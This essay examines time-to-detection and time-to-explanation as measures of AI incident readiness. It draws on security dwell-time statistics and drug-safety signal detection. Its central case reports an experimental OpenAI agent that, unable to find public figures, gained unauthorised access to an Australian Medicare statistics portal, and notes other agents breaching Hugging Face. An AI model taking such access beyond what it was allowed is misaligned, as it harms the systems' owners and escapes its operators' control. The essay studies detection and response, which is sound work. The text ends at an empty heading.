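# Time-to-detection and time-to-explanation as measures of AI incident readiness

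## What the clock measures, from onset to explanation

Time-to-detection is how long an organisation takes to find out that an AI system has failed, and time-to-explanation is how long it then takes to work out why. The first comes from computer security, where teams time how long an intruder stays in a network before anyone notices. The second resembles work in drug safety, where regulators have to establish whether a medicine caused a harm as well as that the harm occurred. For AI, both could measure readiness, meaning an organisation's capacity to respond to a failure, judged before the failure happens. Whether they measure it well depends on exactly which intervals are timed, and a case from 2026 leaves that surprisingly open to argument.

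### The Medicare portal incident

In June 2026, OpenAI was running an experimental model that it did not intend to release. The model worked as an agent, carrying out multi-step tasks by itself with access to the live internet. According to the company statement reproduced in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026), one task was to find government spending per person on skin medicines in parts of the Australian state of Victoria. The model was supposed to use published statistics but had trouble finding them. It then gained non-public access to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal for aggregate data on Australia's public health insurance scheme. Services Australia, the government agency that administers Medicare, runs the portal. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached anyone's medical records.

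The damage seems to have been slight. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* (2026). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese objected to the agent's conduct too, but much of the anger was about how long OpenAI took to tell anyone.

The best record of the delay is almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament in November. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) built a timeline from them, in Australian Eastern Standard Time. The agent entered the portal at around 4 or 5 am on Friday 19 June. Neither OpenAI nor the portal's operators noticed. In July other OpenAI agents breached Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and OpenAI began searching old training and evaluation runs for further victims. By 12 August OpenAI's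 security team had written up the portal incident internally.

At 2.42am on 10 September, OpenAI emailed a Services Australia address meant for security tip-offs from the public. Staff found the email at 2.12pm the next day, during a daily check of the inbox. They began validating it on Monday 14 September and confirmed the weakness in the portal on the 15th. The news reached the prime minister's office nine days after the email. Albanese announced the incident on 24 September, and OpenAI published an apology the following week.

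That apology, OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), is consistent with the tabled documents but less specific. The company said the access happened in June and was discovered in "mid-August". It conceded that "we also should have handled our response better".

### Six moments and the intervals between them

The table sets the incident against six moments that any AI failure can have. Times are Australian unless marked.

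| Moment | OpenAI | Services Australia |
|---|---|---|
| Onset (t0): the failure begins | 19 June, about 4–5am | 19 June, about 4–5am |
| Detection (td): someone responsible for the system recognises that something has gone wrong | by 12 August | 11 September, 2.12pm |
| Attribution (ta): someone traces the failure to the component, version, step or party it came from | by 12 August | 11 September, from OpenAI's email |
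| Notification (tn): one party tells another | sent 10 September, 2.42am | read 11 September, 2.12pm |
| Containment (tc): someone stops further harm, with or without knowing the cause | by 28 September (US date) | under way on 14 September |
| Explanation (te): someone has an account of why the failure happened that predicts when it recurs and what change would prevent it | first public account 28 September (US date) | 15 September, for the weakness in the portal only |

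The two measures are then simple differences:

time-to-detection = td − t0

time-to-explanation = te − td, where te is the date on which the explanation has survived testing

For OpenAI, the first interval is 54 days (11 left in June, 31 in July and 12 in August). This is an upper bound, because the documents give only the date by which the security team had recorded the incident. Someone may have spotted it a few days earlier, which would shorten the first interval and lengthen the second by the same amount. The email came 29 days after that recorded date, making 83 days from onset to notification.

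Other counts of the same interval give 84 days. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), for example, subtracts the two dates Albanese gave, 18 June and 10 September, but the first is an American date and the second an Australian one. In California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, the agent entered the portal in the late morning of 18 June and the email arrived at 9.42am on 9 September. Using either Californian or Australian dates throughout gives 83 days, while mixing them this way gives 84. The exact elapsed time is slightly under 83 days. An error of one day hardly matters over an interval this long. But California and eastern Australia were 17 hours apart, so for a failure caught within an hour, the same mistake would produce an error far larger than the interval itself. Converting every timestamp to a single time zone before subtracting prevents this.

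Attribution cost almost nothing in this case. OpenAI found the incident by searching its own records, so it knew from the start whose agent was responsible, and it named its own model in the email. Services Australia got detection and attribution in the same minute. Had the agency found odd traffic on the portal by itself, it would have had to work out what was behind it. (Security specialists also use "attribution" in a narrower sense, for naming an attacker.)

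Events usually, but not always, follow the order of the rows. Services Australia had "remediation and security hardening" under way on 14 September, a day before it confirmed that the weakness was real. An agency in that position is right not to wait, since closing a suspected hole usually does less harm than leaving it open while someone studies it. Smalley and Greig (2026) reported in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* that OpenAI tightened network restrictions and monitoring in its research environments in response to the Hugging Face breach. It now serves those environments stored copies of web pages instead of the live internet. If the restrictions were in force before 12 August, OpenAI had contained this kind of failure before it detected this instance. Neither Services Australia's remediation nor OpenAI's restrictions required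 anyone to know why the model had behaved as it did.

### Whose clock?

The provider of an AI model or system is the organisation that develops it, and the deployer is the organisation that puts it to use. In June OpenAI was both, but more often they are different organisations. For example, a bank might build a customer-service assistant on a model it rents. Complaints then go to the bank, while the provider keeps the training records and the means of looking inside the model. So the bank might detect a failure within the hour but have no way to explain it.

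Services Australia owned a website that someone else's model had visited. It was neither the model's provider nor its deployer, and its time-to-detection is measured separately. It detected the incident 84 days and nine or ten hours after onset, so the 84-day count is correct for this interval, though not for the earlier one. If the agency's detection is dated to the confirmation on 15 September, the count is 88 days.

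Without the email, that clock might never have stopped. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed before a parliamentary committee in Sydney on 6 October that the breach "might not have been discovered" if the company had kept quiet, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026).

It is sensible to report both the time from onset and the time from notification, because they measure different capacities. Services Australia did badly when measured from onset, since it had 83 days to notice the intrusion from its own side and did not. Counting all 84 days against the agency would still be unfair, because for 29 of them OpenAI knew about the intrusion and the agency had no warning. The agency did passably when measured from notification, taking 35 and a half hours to read the email and four days to confirm the weakness. Counting only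 that time seems too generous, because it leaves out the agency's failure to notice the intrusion on its own.

Kwon explained the 29 days by telling the committee that OpenAI had wanted "to understand more of the facts" before it contacted the organisations affected. OpenAI delayed notification while it worked towards an explanation, and each day of that delay added a day to the agency's time-to-detection. Kwon said the company had learned that it was better to inform people "even with partial information". Dave Orr, head of safeguards at Anthropic, told the same hearing that his firm would have given notice "within a matter of days or sooner" (Pearlman, 2026, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*), though that is easy to promise about a competitor's incident.

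Waiting did not produce a settled account. In its email of 10 September, OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, such as passwords and keys. The statement that Gibson reproduced less than three weeks later lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. The agency could have had a provisional account in August, with corrections afterwards, instead of waiting until September for one that also needed correcting.

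Notification was also spread over more dates than the table suggests. The same review found activity at three other Australian bodies. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI told the Victorian health department on 10 September, the New South Wales crime statistics bureau on 18 September and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare on 24 September. The company considered the last case below its disclosure threshold because the access looked consistent with what the public could do. Within the government, Services Australia passed the Medicare notice to the national cyber security centre on 15 September, four days after reading it. There are therefore several defensible dates for when the government knew. Australia now plans to make AI companies report hacks, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach*.

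### Where the clock starts and where it stops

The failure began on 19 June, but nobody recorded it then. It was a silent failure, one that sets off no alarm and comes to light through an audit, a complaint or chance. OpenAI found it by retrospective review, a search of old records for failures that people missed at the time. Its onset can be dated to within about an hour only because OpenAI had kept records of its agents' activity.

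Such a search is expensive. OpenAI's search covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". Information Age reported from the hearing that by early October the company was spending more than $500,000 a day on it, with AI models working through about 50 petabytes of data on around 7,000 dedicated processors. The review goes back only to November 2025, so a similar failure from October 2025 would fall outside it and might never get an onset date.

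Even with good records, someone has to choose which event counts as the onset. The agent had tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare before it turned to the Medicare portal. If a failed attempt counts as a failure of the system, as it probably should from a safety point of view, the onset moves earlier. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has linked OpenAI agents to probing of the same institute in May and June. If that probing was part of one continuing failure, the onset could be weeks earlier, but nobody has settled whether it was.

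Services Australia's failure was arguably the weakness in its portal, and the agent was only the first visitor known to have used it. The security news site The Record examined archived versions of the portal and traced a relevant change in its access settings to an upgrade in March 2025. On that reading, the agency's clock started about fifteen months before the agent arrived. The Record's analysis left open whether the agent had done anything the site did not invite. That possibility is less plausible now that OpenAI has said its model ran commands and retrieved credentials, but as of early October neither OpenAI nor the government had released the activity logs that would settle the question.

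Each of these onsets fits a different failure, so anyone reporting a time-to-detection has to specify the failure before dating it. For the agent's behaviour, the first action outside what OpenAI had authorised is a reasonable choice, because it is the event that a monitor at OpenAI could have caught.

The clock's other end, explanation, is worse. OpenAI says the incident happened because the model could not find the figures it wanted, was running without the full set of safeguards used in public products, and took unauthorised actions in pursuit of the original question. This may well be true, but it mostly describes the circumstances. OpenAI gives its models a broad range of research questions, and plenty of them must be hard to answer from public sources. The account doesn't show why the model broke in this time instead of reporting that it had found nothing. An explanation, in the sense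 used here, would make it possible to predict which of the two a model will do.

The explanation would also need to pass a test, such as rerunning the task in a sealed copy of the environment, with the figures easy or impossible to find and the safeguards on or off, to see whether the behaviour appears and disappears as predicted. A rule of this kind is needed to determine when the clock stops. Otherwise, te is just the day somebody published an account. If OpenAI's statement of 28 September is enough, its time-to-explanation was about 48 days. If the rule requires a passed test, the clock runs until the explanation passes one. The rule should also be in place before the investigation starts, because organisations usually time themselves.

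The weakness in the portal was much easier to explain. Services Australia confirmed it four days after reading the email, with a weekend in between. There is an obvious way to test a reported weakness in a website, which is to try exploiting it, and an obvious remedy. Explaining why a model chose to look for a weakness is harder because no such test or remedy exists. One incident can therefore have two times-to-explanation, and a figure could be off by weeks if it doesn't specify whether it covers the weakness or the model's choice.

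### Readiness, and what a short time would prove

The intervals measure how an organisation handled a past incident, while readiness depends on how well it could handle one now. OpenAI's 54 days are evidence about the monitoring it had in June, and the company says that monitoring has changed. In September it told the public that its current systems would have caught the Australian activity and paged staff for urgent review. If so, the same failure would now take minutes or hours to detect. Running the June records through the current monitors would test this. A pass would be only partly reassuring, because a monitor that engineers have adjusted with one incident in mind should catch that incident, and the next may look quite different.

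Arrangements on paper are also an uncertain guide. Services Australia had a security operations centre working around the clock and a public inbox that staff checked daily. If staff check an inbox at the same hour each day, a message should wait 24 hours at most, but OpenAI's email waited nearly one and a half times that long.

Short detection and explanation times can come from good monitoring, but they can also come from a failure too conspicuous to miss, a tip-off, or a loose standard for what counts as explained. The numbers can also look better because an incident was never found. If OpenAI had never gone back through its old runs, the Medicare incident would quite likely have stayed out of its records, and its typical time-to-detection would have looked shorter. Even if OpenAI detects its next incident in an hour and explains it in a day, that would prove little about how it would handle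 the one after.

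## How security teams time the discovery of intrusions

Computer security has many years of records of when intrusions began and when they were detected, enough to study what changes detection times from year to year, which a single incident can't show. The best-known collection comes from Mandiant, a Google-owned firm that investigates break-ins, and its latest edition is *M-Trends 2026* (2026). Its headline figure is dwell time, the number of days an intruder spends in a network before anyone detects them. Dwell time is thus a time-to-detection measured from the intruder's arrival.

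### Working back from the alert

Investigators work backwards to find when an intrusion began. They start from an alert, a ransom note or a call from the police, and ask which account or program was responsible, when it first behaved unusually, and which machine it came from. They then ask the same questions about that machine, and continue until they find no more traces. They take the date of the oldest trace as the start of the intrusion. Teams usually work out the detection time afterwards, because clear evidence that an incident is happening doesn't show when it began, according to TechTarget's *10 important incident response metrics and how to use them*.

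In September 2025, extortionists emailed organisations that ran Oracle's E-Business Suite, a package for finance and operations, and said they had stolen documents. Mandiant investigated related cases and found successful break-ins in August and attempts going back to July. Dwell time measures how long an intruder has been inside a system, so it has to start in August. For an AI agent, though, the failed attempts probably count too.

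Investigators often lack the evidence to trace an intrusion back to its start. For 34% of the intrusions in Mandiant's *M-Trends 2025 Report* (2025), they could not determine how the intruder had got in, which suggests gaps in the victims' logging. The executive edition of Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) describes intrusions using BRICKSTORM, a program that gives attackers a hidden way back into a network. Those intruders stayed for 393 days on average, while the standard practice is to keep logs for 90 days. A company that follows this practice and has no other evidence cannot trace such an intruder back any further than that. Some intruders also wipe logs or falsify the dates on files.

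Most of these gaps make a dwell time look shorter than it was. The organisation with the poorest records may well report the shortest dwell time, and one that starts keeping its logs for longer may see its reported dwell time rise. Staged attacks avoid this problem because whoever runs the exercise knows when it began. Mandiant advises its clients to time their security teams this way.

Definitions also differ on when the interval ends. Mandiant stops counting when someone detects the intruder. Cloud Security Alliance's *Incident Response and the Need for Speed* (2021), an article first published on the security company Vectra's website, counts until someone has removed the intruder. This adds the clean-up time to the intrusion's dwell time.

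### One incident, three MTTRs

Inside a company, the people who handle alerts divide the time into shorter stages and average each over many incidents. The abbreviations for these averages begin with MTT, for "mean time to". Suppose an intruder gets in at 9.00 and starts disrupting customers at 10.00. An alert fires at 11.00, an analyst opens it at 11.20, and by 12.00 the analyst knows what sort of attack it is. At 13.00 the analyst cuts the intruder off, which also ends the disruption. Engineers finish restoring the damaged systems at 18.00.

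The table applies the common measures to this incident. The definitions of detection and acknowledgement follow the Cloud Security Alliance article. The definition of recovery follows *Incident Metrics*, a page in the public handbook of GitLab, which runs a platform for software developers. The other definitions follow TechTarget.

| Measure | Runs from | Runs to | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to detect (MTTD) | intruder enters | alert fires | 2 hours |
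| Time to acknowledge (MTTA) | alert fires | analyst starts work | 20 minutes |
| Time to identify (MTTI) | analyst starts work | analyst knows what the attack is | 40 minutes |
| Time to respond (MTTR) | analyst knows what the attack is | intruder is out | 1 hour |
| Time to contain (MTTC) | intruder enters | intruder is out | 4 hours |
| Time to recovery (MTTR) | customers first suffer | customers stop suffering | 3 hours |
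| Time to restore or resolve (MTTR) | intruder is out | systems are back to normal | 5 hours |

The MTTR of this incident is therefore one, three or five hours, depending on what the R stands for. The M usually stands for "mean", but GitLab uses the median and still calls the result MTTR. If nobody recorded when customers were first affected, GitLab counts from when someone declared the incident. This lets it calculate a figure for nearly every serious incident, but for those without a recorded start, the figure leaves out the time before anyone noticed the problem.

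Here, an alert counts as a detection only once someone has read it. In the example, detection happens at 11.20, so time-to-detection covers both MTTD and MTTA. A twenty-minute delay makes little difference, but a warning can wait much longer, as OpenAI's email to Services Australia did.

None of these measures is a time-to-explanation. Identification comes closest, but TechTarget asks only that the team understand the attack "in broad terms, if not in deep detail". For underlying causes, it recommends tracking the percentage of incidents that get a root cause analysis, but not how long the analysis takes. It recommends this because, as it rightly points out, a team can contain incidents faster and faster while the same kind of break-in keeps happening.

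### Fifteen years of dwell times

The first M-Trends report appeared in 2010, though the series Mandiant now publishes begins with 2011. Each edition covers roughly the year before the one in its title, so the 2026 edition gives the figure for 2025. All times in the table are medians, in days.

| Year | All cases | Victim found it | Someone else told the victim | Share the victim found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
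| 2011 | 416 | – | – | 6% |
| 2012 | 243 | – | – | 37% |
| 2013 | 229 | – | – | 33% |
| 2014 | 205 | – | – | 31% |
| 2015 | 146 | 56 | 320 | 47% |
| 2016 | 99 | 80 | 107 | 53% |
| 2017 | 101 | 57.5 | 186 | 62% |
| 2018 | 78 | 50.5 | 184 | 59% |
| 2019 | 56 | 30 | 141 | 47% |
| 2020 | 24 | 12 | 73 | 59% |
| 2021 | 21 | 18 | 28 | 53% |
| 2022 | 16 | 13 | 19 | 37% |
| 2023 | 10 | 9 | 13 | 46% |
| 2024 | 11 | 10 | 11 | 43% |
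| 2025 | 14 | 9 | 25 | 52% |

The periods vary slightly. The 2021 figure covers the fifteen months from October 2020 (Google Cloud, 2022). Mandiant described the rise from 10 to 11 days in 2024 as the first since the report began, but its own table shows an earlier rise, from 99 to 101 days in 2017.

The sample matters more, because it includes only targeted attacks that Mandiant investigated. Those investigations took its staff more than 500,000 hours in 2025. An organisation that catches an intruder within the hour has little reason to call in an outside firm, so the series leaves out many of the fastest detections. It also leaves out every intrusion that the organisation never noticed.

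Part of the fall from 416 days to 14 must be real progress. The median for intrusions that victims found themselves fell from 56 days in 2015 to 9 in 2025, which is hard to explain without better monitoring. Between 2017 and 2024, the overall median fell from 101 days to 11, even though the share of intrusions that victims found themselves dropped from its peak of 62% to 43%.

For 2025, Mandiant groups intrusions by how the victim learned of them. Victims found 52% of intrusions themselves, after a median of 9 days. Outsiders such as the police or a security company told the victim in 34% of cases, after a median of 26 days. In the remaining 14%, the attacker told the victim, after a median of 7 days, the shortest of the three.

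The combined median for outsiders and attackers rose from 11 days in 2024 to 25 in 2025, even though the outsiders' median was 26 days in both years and the attackers' rose only from 5 to 7. A pooled median can change this much when few cases fall between the two groups, but a change in how Mandiant grouped the cases could also explain the rise.

### How ransomware shortens the median

Ransomware encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment for unlocking them. The attacker has to reveal the intrusion to get paid, and usually wants the money soon. In 2024, attackers revealed 49% of the ransomware intrusions that Mandiant investigated and 5% of the others. The median dwell time for ransomware was 6 days, compared with 11 days for all cases.

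More ransomware can therefore lower the overall median dwell time even if no one's defences improve. Suppose five organisations discover intruders after 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 days, which gives a median of 30. If the same five take just as long the next year, but four others receive ransom notes on day 4, the median of the nine cases is 10 days. SecurityWeek made this point about the figures for 2021, when ransomware had a median dwell time of four days in the Americas and in Europe, the Middle East and Africa.

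Conversely, a smaller share of ransomware should raise the overall median. Ransomware fell from 21% of cases in 2024 to 13% in 2025, and the median rose from 11 days to 14. The published breakdown allows a rough estimate of how much the decline in ransomware contributed. Victims learned of 45.1% of intrusions within a week in 2024 and 41.5% in 2025, a drop of 3.6 percentage points. In 2025 the proportion was 48.1% for ransomware and 40.5% for other intrusions. If ransomware had still made up 21% of cases, the overall figure would have been about 42.1%. The smaller share of ransomware therefore accounts for only about 0.6 points of the drop, or a sixth.

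Mandiant attributes the longer median mainly to espionage and to North Korean IT workers who get themselves hired under false identities. Both kinds of case had a median dwell time of 122 days. This is another change in the mix of cases, caused by more slow ones rather than fewer quick ones. *M-Trends 2026*, the firm's announcement of the report (Kutscher, 2026), instead says that attackers have become more sophisticated at evading defences. Both explanations could be true. Victims also found a larger share of intrusions themselves than in 2024, and found them a day sooner, so the overall median rose even though defenders seem to have improved slightly.

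The ransomware cases are stranger still. Victims found 30% of them in 2024, after a median of 29 days, and 41% in 2025, after 12 days. This looks like a clear improvement, yet the median for all ransomware cases rose from 6 days to 9. Part of the reason is that attackers, who gave notice after 5 days in both years, announced fewer of the intrusions. Even the faster defenders of 2025 took longer than a ransom note. (Outsiders' warnings also came later, after 8 days instead of 5, and with ransomware at 13% of the sample a few cases could shift any of these medians.)

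Searching more diligently can also increase the median time to detection, because it uncovers older intrusions. The median in Europe, the Middle East and Africa rose from 106 days to 175 in 2017, according to Bisson (2018). Stuart McKenzie, a vice president at Mandiant, said this was partly because organisations had found intrusions that had been active for hundreds of days. He called finding them "obviously a positive development". OpenAI's search through its old agent runs can increase measured detection times in the same way.

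### Days against minutes

A dwell time of 14 days is short by the standards of 2011, but intruders usually need far less time to move from the first system they access to another. The security vendor CrowdStrike calls this period breakout time. For criminal intrusions in 2025, CrowdStrike (2026) put the average at 29 minutes and the fastest at 27 seconds. CrowdStrike (2024) gave averages of 84 minutes for 2022 and 62 minutes for 2023. The company describes the change from 2024 to 2025 as a 65% increase in speed, which implies that the average time fell by about 40%, from about 48 minutes to 29.

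These figures come from a vendor, and alarming figures help sell its products. They also exclude intruders whom defenders stopped on the first machine, since those intruders never broke out. But there is other evidence that attackers have sped up. Some criminal groups specialise in getting into networks and then hand their access to a second group. Kutscher reports that the median time before the hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. In a case that CrowdStrike (2026) described in August, criminals stole data less than five minutes after taking over an account.

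The median dwell time of 14 days is almost 700 times the average breakout time of 29 minutes. The comparison is crude, because the median covers all intruders while the average covers only criminals, and the two firms see different victims. But no reasonable correction would close a gap of that size. Even if the median dwell time fell to a week, it would be about 350 times the average breakout time. A defender who wants to confine intruders to one machine needs to know how often the team catches them within about half an hour. M-Trends does not report this, because its shortest category is "a week or less".

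### Who found the problem

Security teams also track who noticed an intrusion, because a short detection time can come from a working alarm or from a ransom note. GitLab's published target is to detect internally more than 80% of its S1 and S2 incidents, the two most serious grades. The target covers service failures in general, including those with no intruder involved.

GitLab counts an incident as internally detected if it has at least one linked alert and the first of those alerts fired no later than when the incident record was created. This excludes incidents that an engineer declares by hand after seeing something odd on a screen. Mandiant would count these as internal detection because its definition includes staff reports of suspicious activity, so the two companies' percentages are not comparable.

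GitLab's test can also count too many incidents as internally detected. Its stated aim is to detect incidents "before the first customer report", but it compares the alert only with the incident record. If a customer complains at 10.00, an alert fires at 10.05 and staff open an incident at 10.10, the incident counts as internally detected even though the customer was first. Adding the time of the first complaint to the test would fix this.

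The share of intrusions that victims detect themselves means little without the time they took to detect them. In Mandiant's sample, this share was highest in 2017, at 62%, but victims who found their own intruders that year took a median of 57.5 days.

### From intruders to models

Much of this applies to AI. An agent's actions can leave timestamps just as an intruder's do, and investigators can work back through them to an onset, as OpenAI did for the Medicare portal. Deleted logs will cause the same problems. Changes in the mix of incidents will also affect the median time-to-detection. If a year brings many chatbot blunders that users post online within the hour, the median for AI failures will fall, even if nobody's monitoring has improved.

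Classifying intrusions by who noticed them is also useful, but the categories need some refining. OpenAI's discovery of the Medicare incident was internal by Mandiant's definition, but it would fail GitLab's test because it came from a search rather than an alert. Counting alerts and retrospective searches separately would make sense for AI incidents. Services Australia's case is harder to classify because the outside company that notified it was also responsible for the agent that got in.

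The idea of an intruder doesn't carry over to AI models. An intruder comes from outside the network, so investigators can stop tracing once they find where the intruder got in. Once defenders have removed the intruder and repaired the damage, the system should work as its owners intended. A model, however, is a component that somebody installed on purpose. Investigators can trace its bad behaviour back to the first bad action, then to its deployment and then to its training, without ever reaching a point at which something got in. Removing the model also means losing whatever it was there to do.

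The nearest equivalent in security to a faulty AI model is probably the North Korean IT worker hired under a false identity. These workers had real jobs and access, and Mandiant found that in cases up to 2024 they mostly did the work their employers were paying for. Their median dwell time in 2025 was nearly nine times the overall median, and several of these intrusions lasted more than a year. This suggests that detection is much slower when the culprit has a legitimate role, although these workers were also trying to stay hidden, which a faulty model may not be. Each case still has a clear start, the day the employer hired the worker.

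CrowdStrike (2026) reports that AI agents already trigger many of the leads its analysts have to check, and that this makes it harder to tell malicious activity from expected AI behaviour. An analyst can sometimes confirm an intrusion by finding an account or program that should not be there, but an agent that has gone wrong is an expected program running under an expected account, so the analyst has to know what the agent was supposed to be doing.

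## How drug-safety monitoring finds a harm and establishes its cause

In drug-safety monitoring, or pharmacovigilance, the suspected cause is also present on purpose, because a doctor prescribed the drug. Most of the harms a drug might cause, such as rashes and heart attacks, also happen to people who never took it. Noticing a possible harm and establishing that the drug caused it are therefore separate steps, and years can pass between them.

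### From a doctor's report to a signal

Suppose a patient develops a rash two weeks after starting a new drug. The doctor suspects the drug and reports the case to the national regulator or to the manufacturer, which must pass it on by a legal deadline. Such a report, called a spontaneous report, depends on a doctor or patient suspecting the drug and choosing to report it, and the suspicion may be wrong.

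In the European Union, these reports go into EudraVigilance, a database that the European Medicines Agency (EMA) runs. It received 1,765,581 reports in 2025 about medicines already on sale, according to EMA's *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026). Many were follow-ups, so they covered about 1.13 million separate cases. EMA also checked 202,820 pairs of suspected duplicates, because one patient reported by two people can otherwise look like two patients.

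Software then produces statistical summaries for each substance every one, three or six months. Staff check these for signals, which are evidence suggesting a possible new harm that warrants investigation. A pattern in the reports for a rarely checked drug can therefore go unnoticed for months. Some conditions get attention whatever the statistics show, because they are serious and often caused by medicines. *Signal management* describes EMA's list of these "designated medical events".

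EMA reviewed 1,201 potential signals in 2025. About two-thirds came from screening the database and most of the rest from the scientific literature. By the end of the year it had closed 894, was monitoring 99 and was still reviewing 175. It had sent the other 33 to its risk assessment committee, which received 27 more from national regulators. The committee recommended new product information for 26 of these 60 signals and found ordinary monitoring sufficient for 12. One, about elderly people who needed hospital treatment after a chikungunya vaccine, led to a formal review. The remaining 21 were still open.

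### The proportional reporting ratio

The simplest screening statistic is the proportional reporting ratio, or PRR. It compares the share of one drug's reports that mention an event with the share among reports for all other drugs.

| | Mention the event | Don't mention it | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug of interest | a = 20 | b = 180 | 200 |
| All other drugs | c = 100 | d = 9,900 | 10,000 |

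PRR = [a/(a+b)] / [c/(c+d)] = (20/200) / (100/10,000) = 0.10/0.01 = 10

The event is ten times as common among this drug's reports as among the others. One set of criteria for a signal, used in *Real-World Data on Severe Cutaneous Adverse Reactions to Drugs*, requires at least three cases, a PRR of at least 2, a 95% confidence interval entirely above 1, and a chi-squared statistic of at least 4. (Chi-squared measures how far the counts differ from those expected if the drug and the event were unrelated.) The example easily meets these criteria, with a confidence interval of about 6.3 to 15.8 and a chi-squared of about 137.

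A PRR of 10 does not mean that the drug makes the event ten times as likely. The 200 in the calculation is a number of reports, and the database doesn't show how many people took the drug. The 20 events would represent 2% of patients if a thousand people took it, but one in 50,000 if a million did, and there may be other, unreported events. For this reason, *Adverse event signals associated with targeted therapy plus chemotherapy in colorectal cancer* warns that such analyses of the US Food and Drug Administration's database cannot estimate absolute or relative risk.

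The ratio can also change when the risk doesn't. Suppose the manufacturer gives the pill a new coating, and 100 of the 180 other complaints, mostly about nausea, disappear. Now 20 of 100 reports mention the event and the PRR rises to 20, although patients suffer the event as often as before. Suppose instead that a scandal over a different drug adds 900 reports of the same event to the comparison group. The PRR falls to about 1.1 and the signal disappears. Specialists call this masking, and EMA's methods group has studied how much masking COVID-19 caused.

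### Would screening have found known harms sooner?

Researchers can test a screening method on old reports, using a dated list of harms that regulators later recognised. In EMA's *Validation of statistical signal detection procedures in eudravigilance post-authorization data* (2010), Yolanda Alvarez and colleagues applied a PRR-based screen to 191 products. Between September 2003 and March 2007, those products' official information gained 532 adverse reactions, 405 of them medically important.

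The screen flagged 217 of the 405 harms before regulators had raised them by other means, with an average lead of 2.45 years. It flagged 79 later than the regulators did and missed 109 during the study period. The average lead covers only the 217 harms flagged early, so it doesn't show that screening generally finds harms two and a half years sooner. The screen also produced 1,561 alerts that someone would have had to evaluate, or 7.2 for each harm it caught early. That seems a reasonable amount of work for a warning that early, though an alert saves time only if the person who evaluates it takes it seriously.

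Haguinet, Painter and colleagues (2026), most of whom work for the drug company GSK, ran a more recent test in *Semantic Similarity‐Informed Bayesian Borrowing for Quantitative Signal Detection of Adverse Events*. They used reports to the FDA on 69 drugs approved in 2015 and 2016 to check whether alerts came before adverse reactions appeared on US labels. A standard method, which compares observed with expected numbers of reports much as the PRR does, caught 50.1% of the reactions in time. Its precision, the share of its alerts that were correct, was 16.1%.

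The new method draws on reports of medically similar events. Reports of swelling around the eye, for example, can strengthen the evidence about swollen eyelids, although the standard method treats the two as unrelated. It raised the share of harms caught to 57.0% but lowered precision to 14.5%. It also detected harms more than five months earlier on average.

I'd be careless to take the five months at face value, and so would a regulator.

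When only one method detected a harm, Haguinet and colleagues assigned the other a detection date of early 2020, just after the study period. The new method detected 165 harms that the standard one missed, while the standard method detected three that the new one missed, so these assumed dates account for part of the new method's lead. Part of the lead also comes from the new method raising alerts more readily. When the team loosened the standard method's threshold until its precision was about the same as the new method's, the lead shrank to 0.39 of a quarter, or roughly five weeks.

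### Watching patients whose exposure is known

Spontaneous reports lack data on exposure, meaning how many people took a drug and for how long. Insurance claims and health records supply this data because they record prescriptions whether or not anything goes wrong. The FDA created its Sentinel System in 2008 to use such records. By 2016, it covered 178 million health plan members, according to *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?* (Patadia, Schuemie and colleagues, 2018).

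A Sentinel pilot looked at ACE inhibitors, blood-pressure drugs that doctors already knew could cause angioedema, a dangerous swelling. *Sequential and SequentialDesign* (Maro, Fireman and colleagues, 2018) reports 530 cases among new users of ACE inhibitors in 67,665 person-years (a person-year is one person taking the drug for one year). New users of beta blockers, the comparison drugs, had 132 cases in 47,898 person-years. The rates were 7.8 and 2.8 cases per thousand person-years. The ACE inhibitors therefore carried almost three times the risk, or about five extra cases per thousand person-years, and neither figure can be calculated from a PRR.

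New records arrive in batches, and testing for harm after each batch raises the chance of a false alarm. At the usual 5% threshold, a single test of a harmless drug has a 5% chance of a false alarm. With ten independent tests, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Successive tests on a growing dataset share much of their data, so the chance is lower, about 19% for ten evenly spaced tests, but that is still nearly four times the intended rate.

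Sequential testing solves this by fixing the false-alarm rate for the whole surveillance period and dividing it among the looks at the data. An exercise in Maro and colleagues' slides compares two equal groups of patients. By the second look, 23 patients on the new drug and 12 on the comparison drug have had the harmful outcome. If the drugs were equally safe, chance would produce a split at least this unfavourable to the new drug about 4.5% of the time. That would be a signal at the 5% level if this were the only planned test. But if the plan allows 3% for the first two looks and keeps 2% for later ones, the result isn't strong enough, and the monitors have to wait for more data.

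The same slides show the downside of checking the data often. The figures below are for designs with a 90% chance of detecting a doubled risk and a 5% overall chance of a false alarm.

| Number of tests | Average events before a signal | Most events needed |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous testing | 44.2 | 112 |
| Four | 50.4 | 92 |
| Two | 57.5 | 84 |
| One | 78 | 78 |

Continuous testing finds a doubled risk after an average of 44 events instead of 78, but if no signal appears, monitors must continue until they have counted 112 events. This is usually worthwhile for a serious harm, because the extra counting is needed mainly for drugs that are safe or nearly so.

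Even when exposure is known, detection can take a long time. *Early detection of adverse drug events within population-based health networks* (2007) applied sequential testing to old records from nine US health plans. The tests detected four of five known harms, after 13 to 39 months of surveillance, and raised no alarm for two drug–event pairs with no known link. Rare harms are even harder to detect. Maro and colleagues' slides include a British trial of the method on 533,110 flu vaccinations from the 2013–14 season. If the vaccine had doubled the risk of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disorder, the system would have had at most a one-in-three chance of detecting the increase by April.

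### Did the drug do it?

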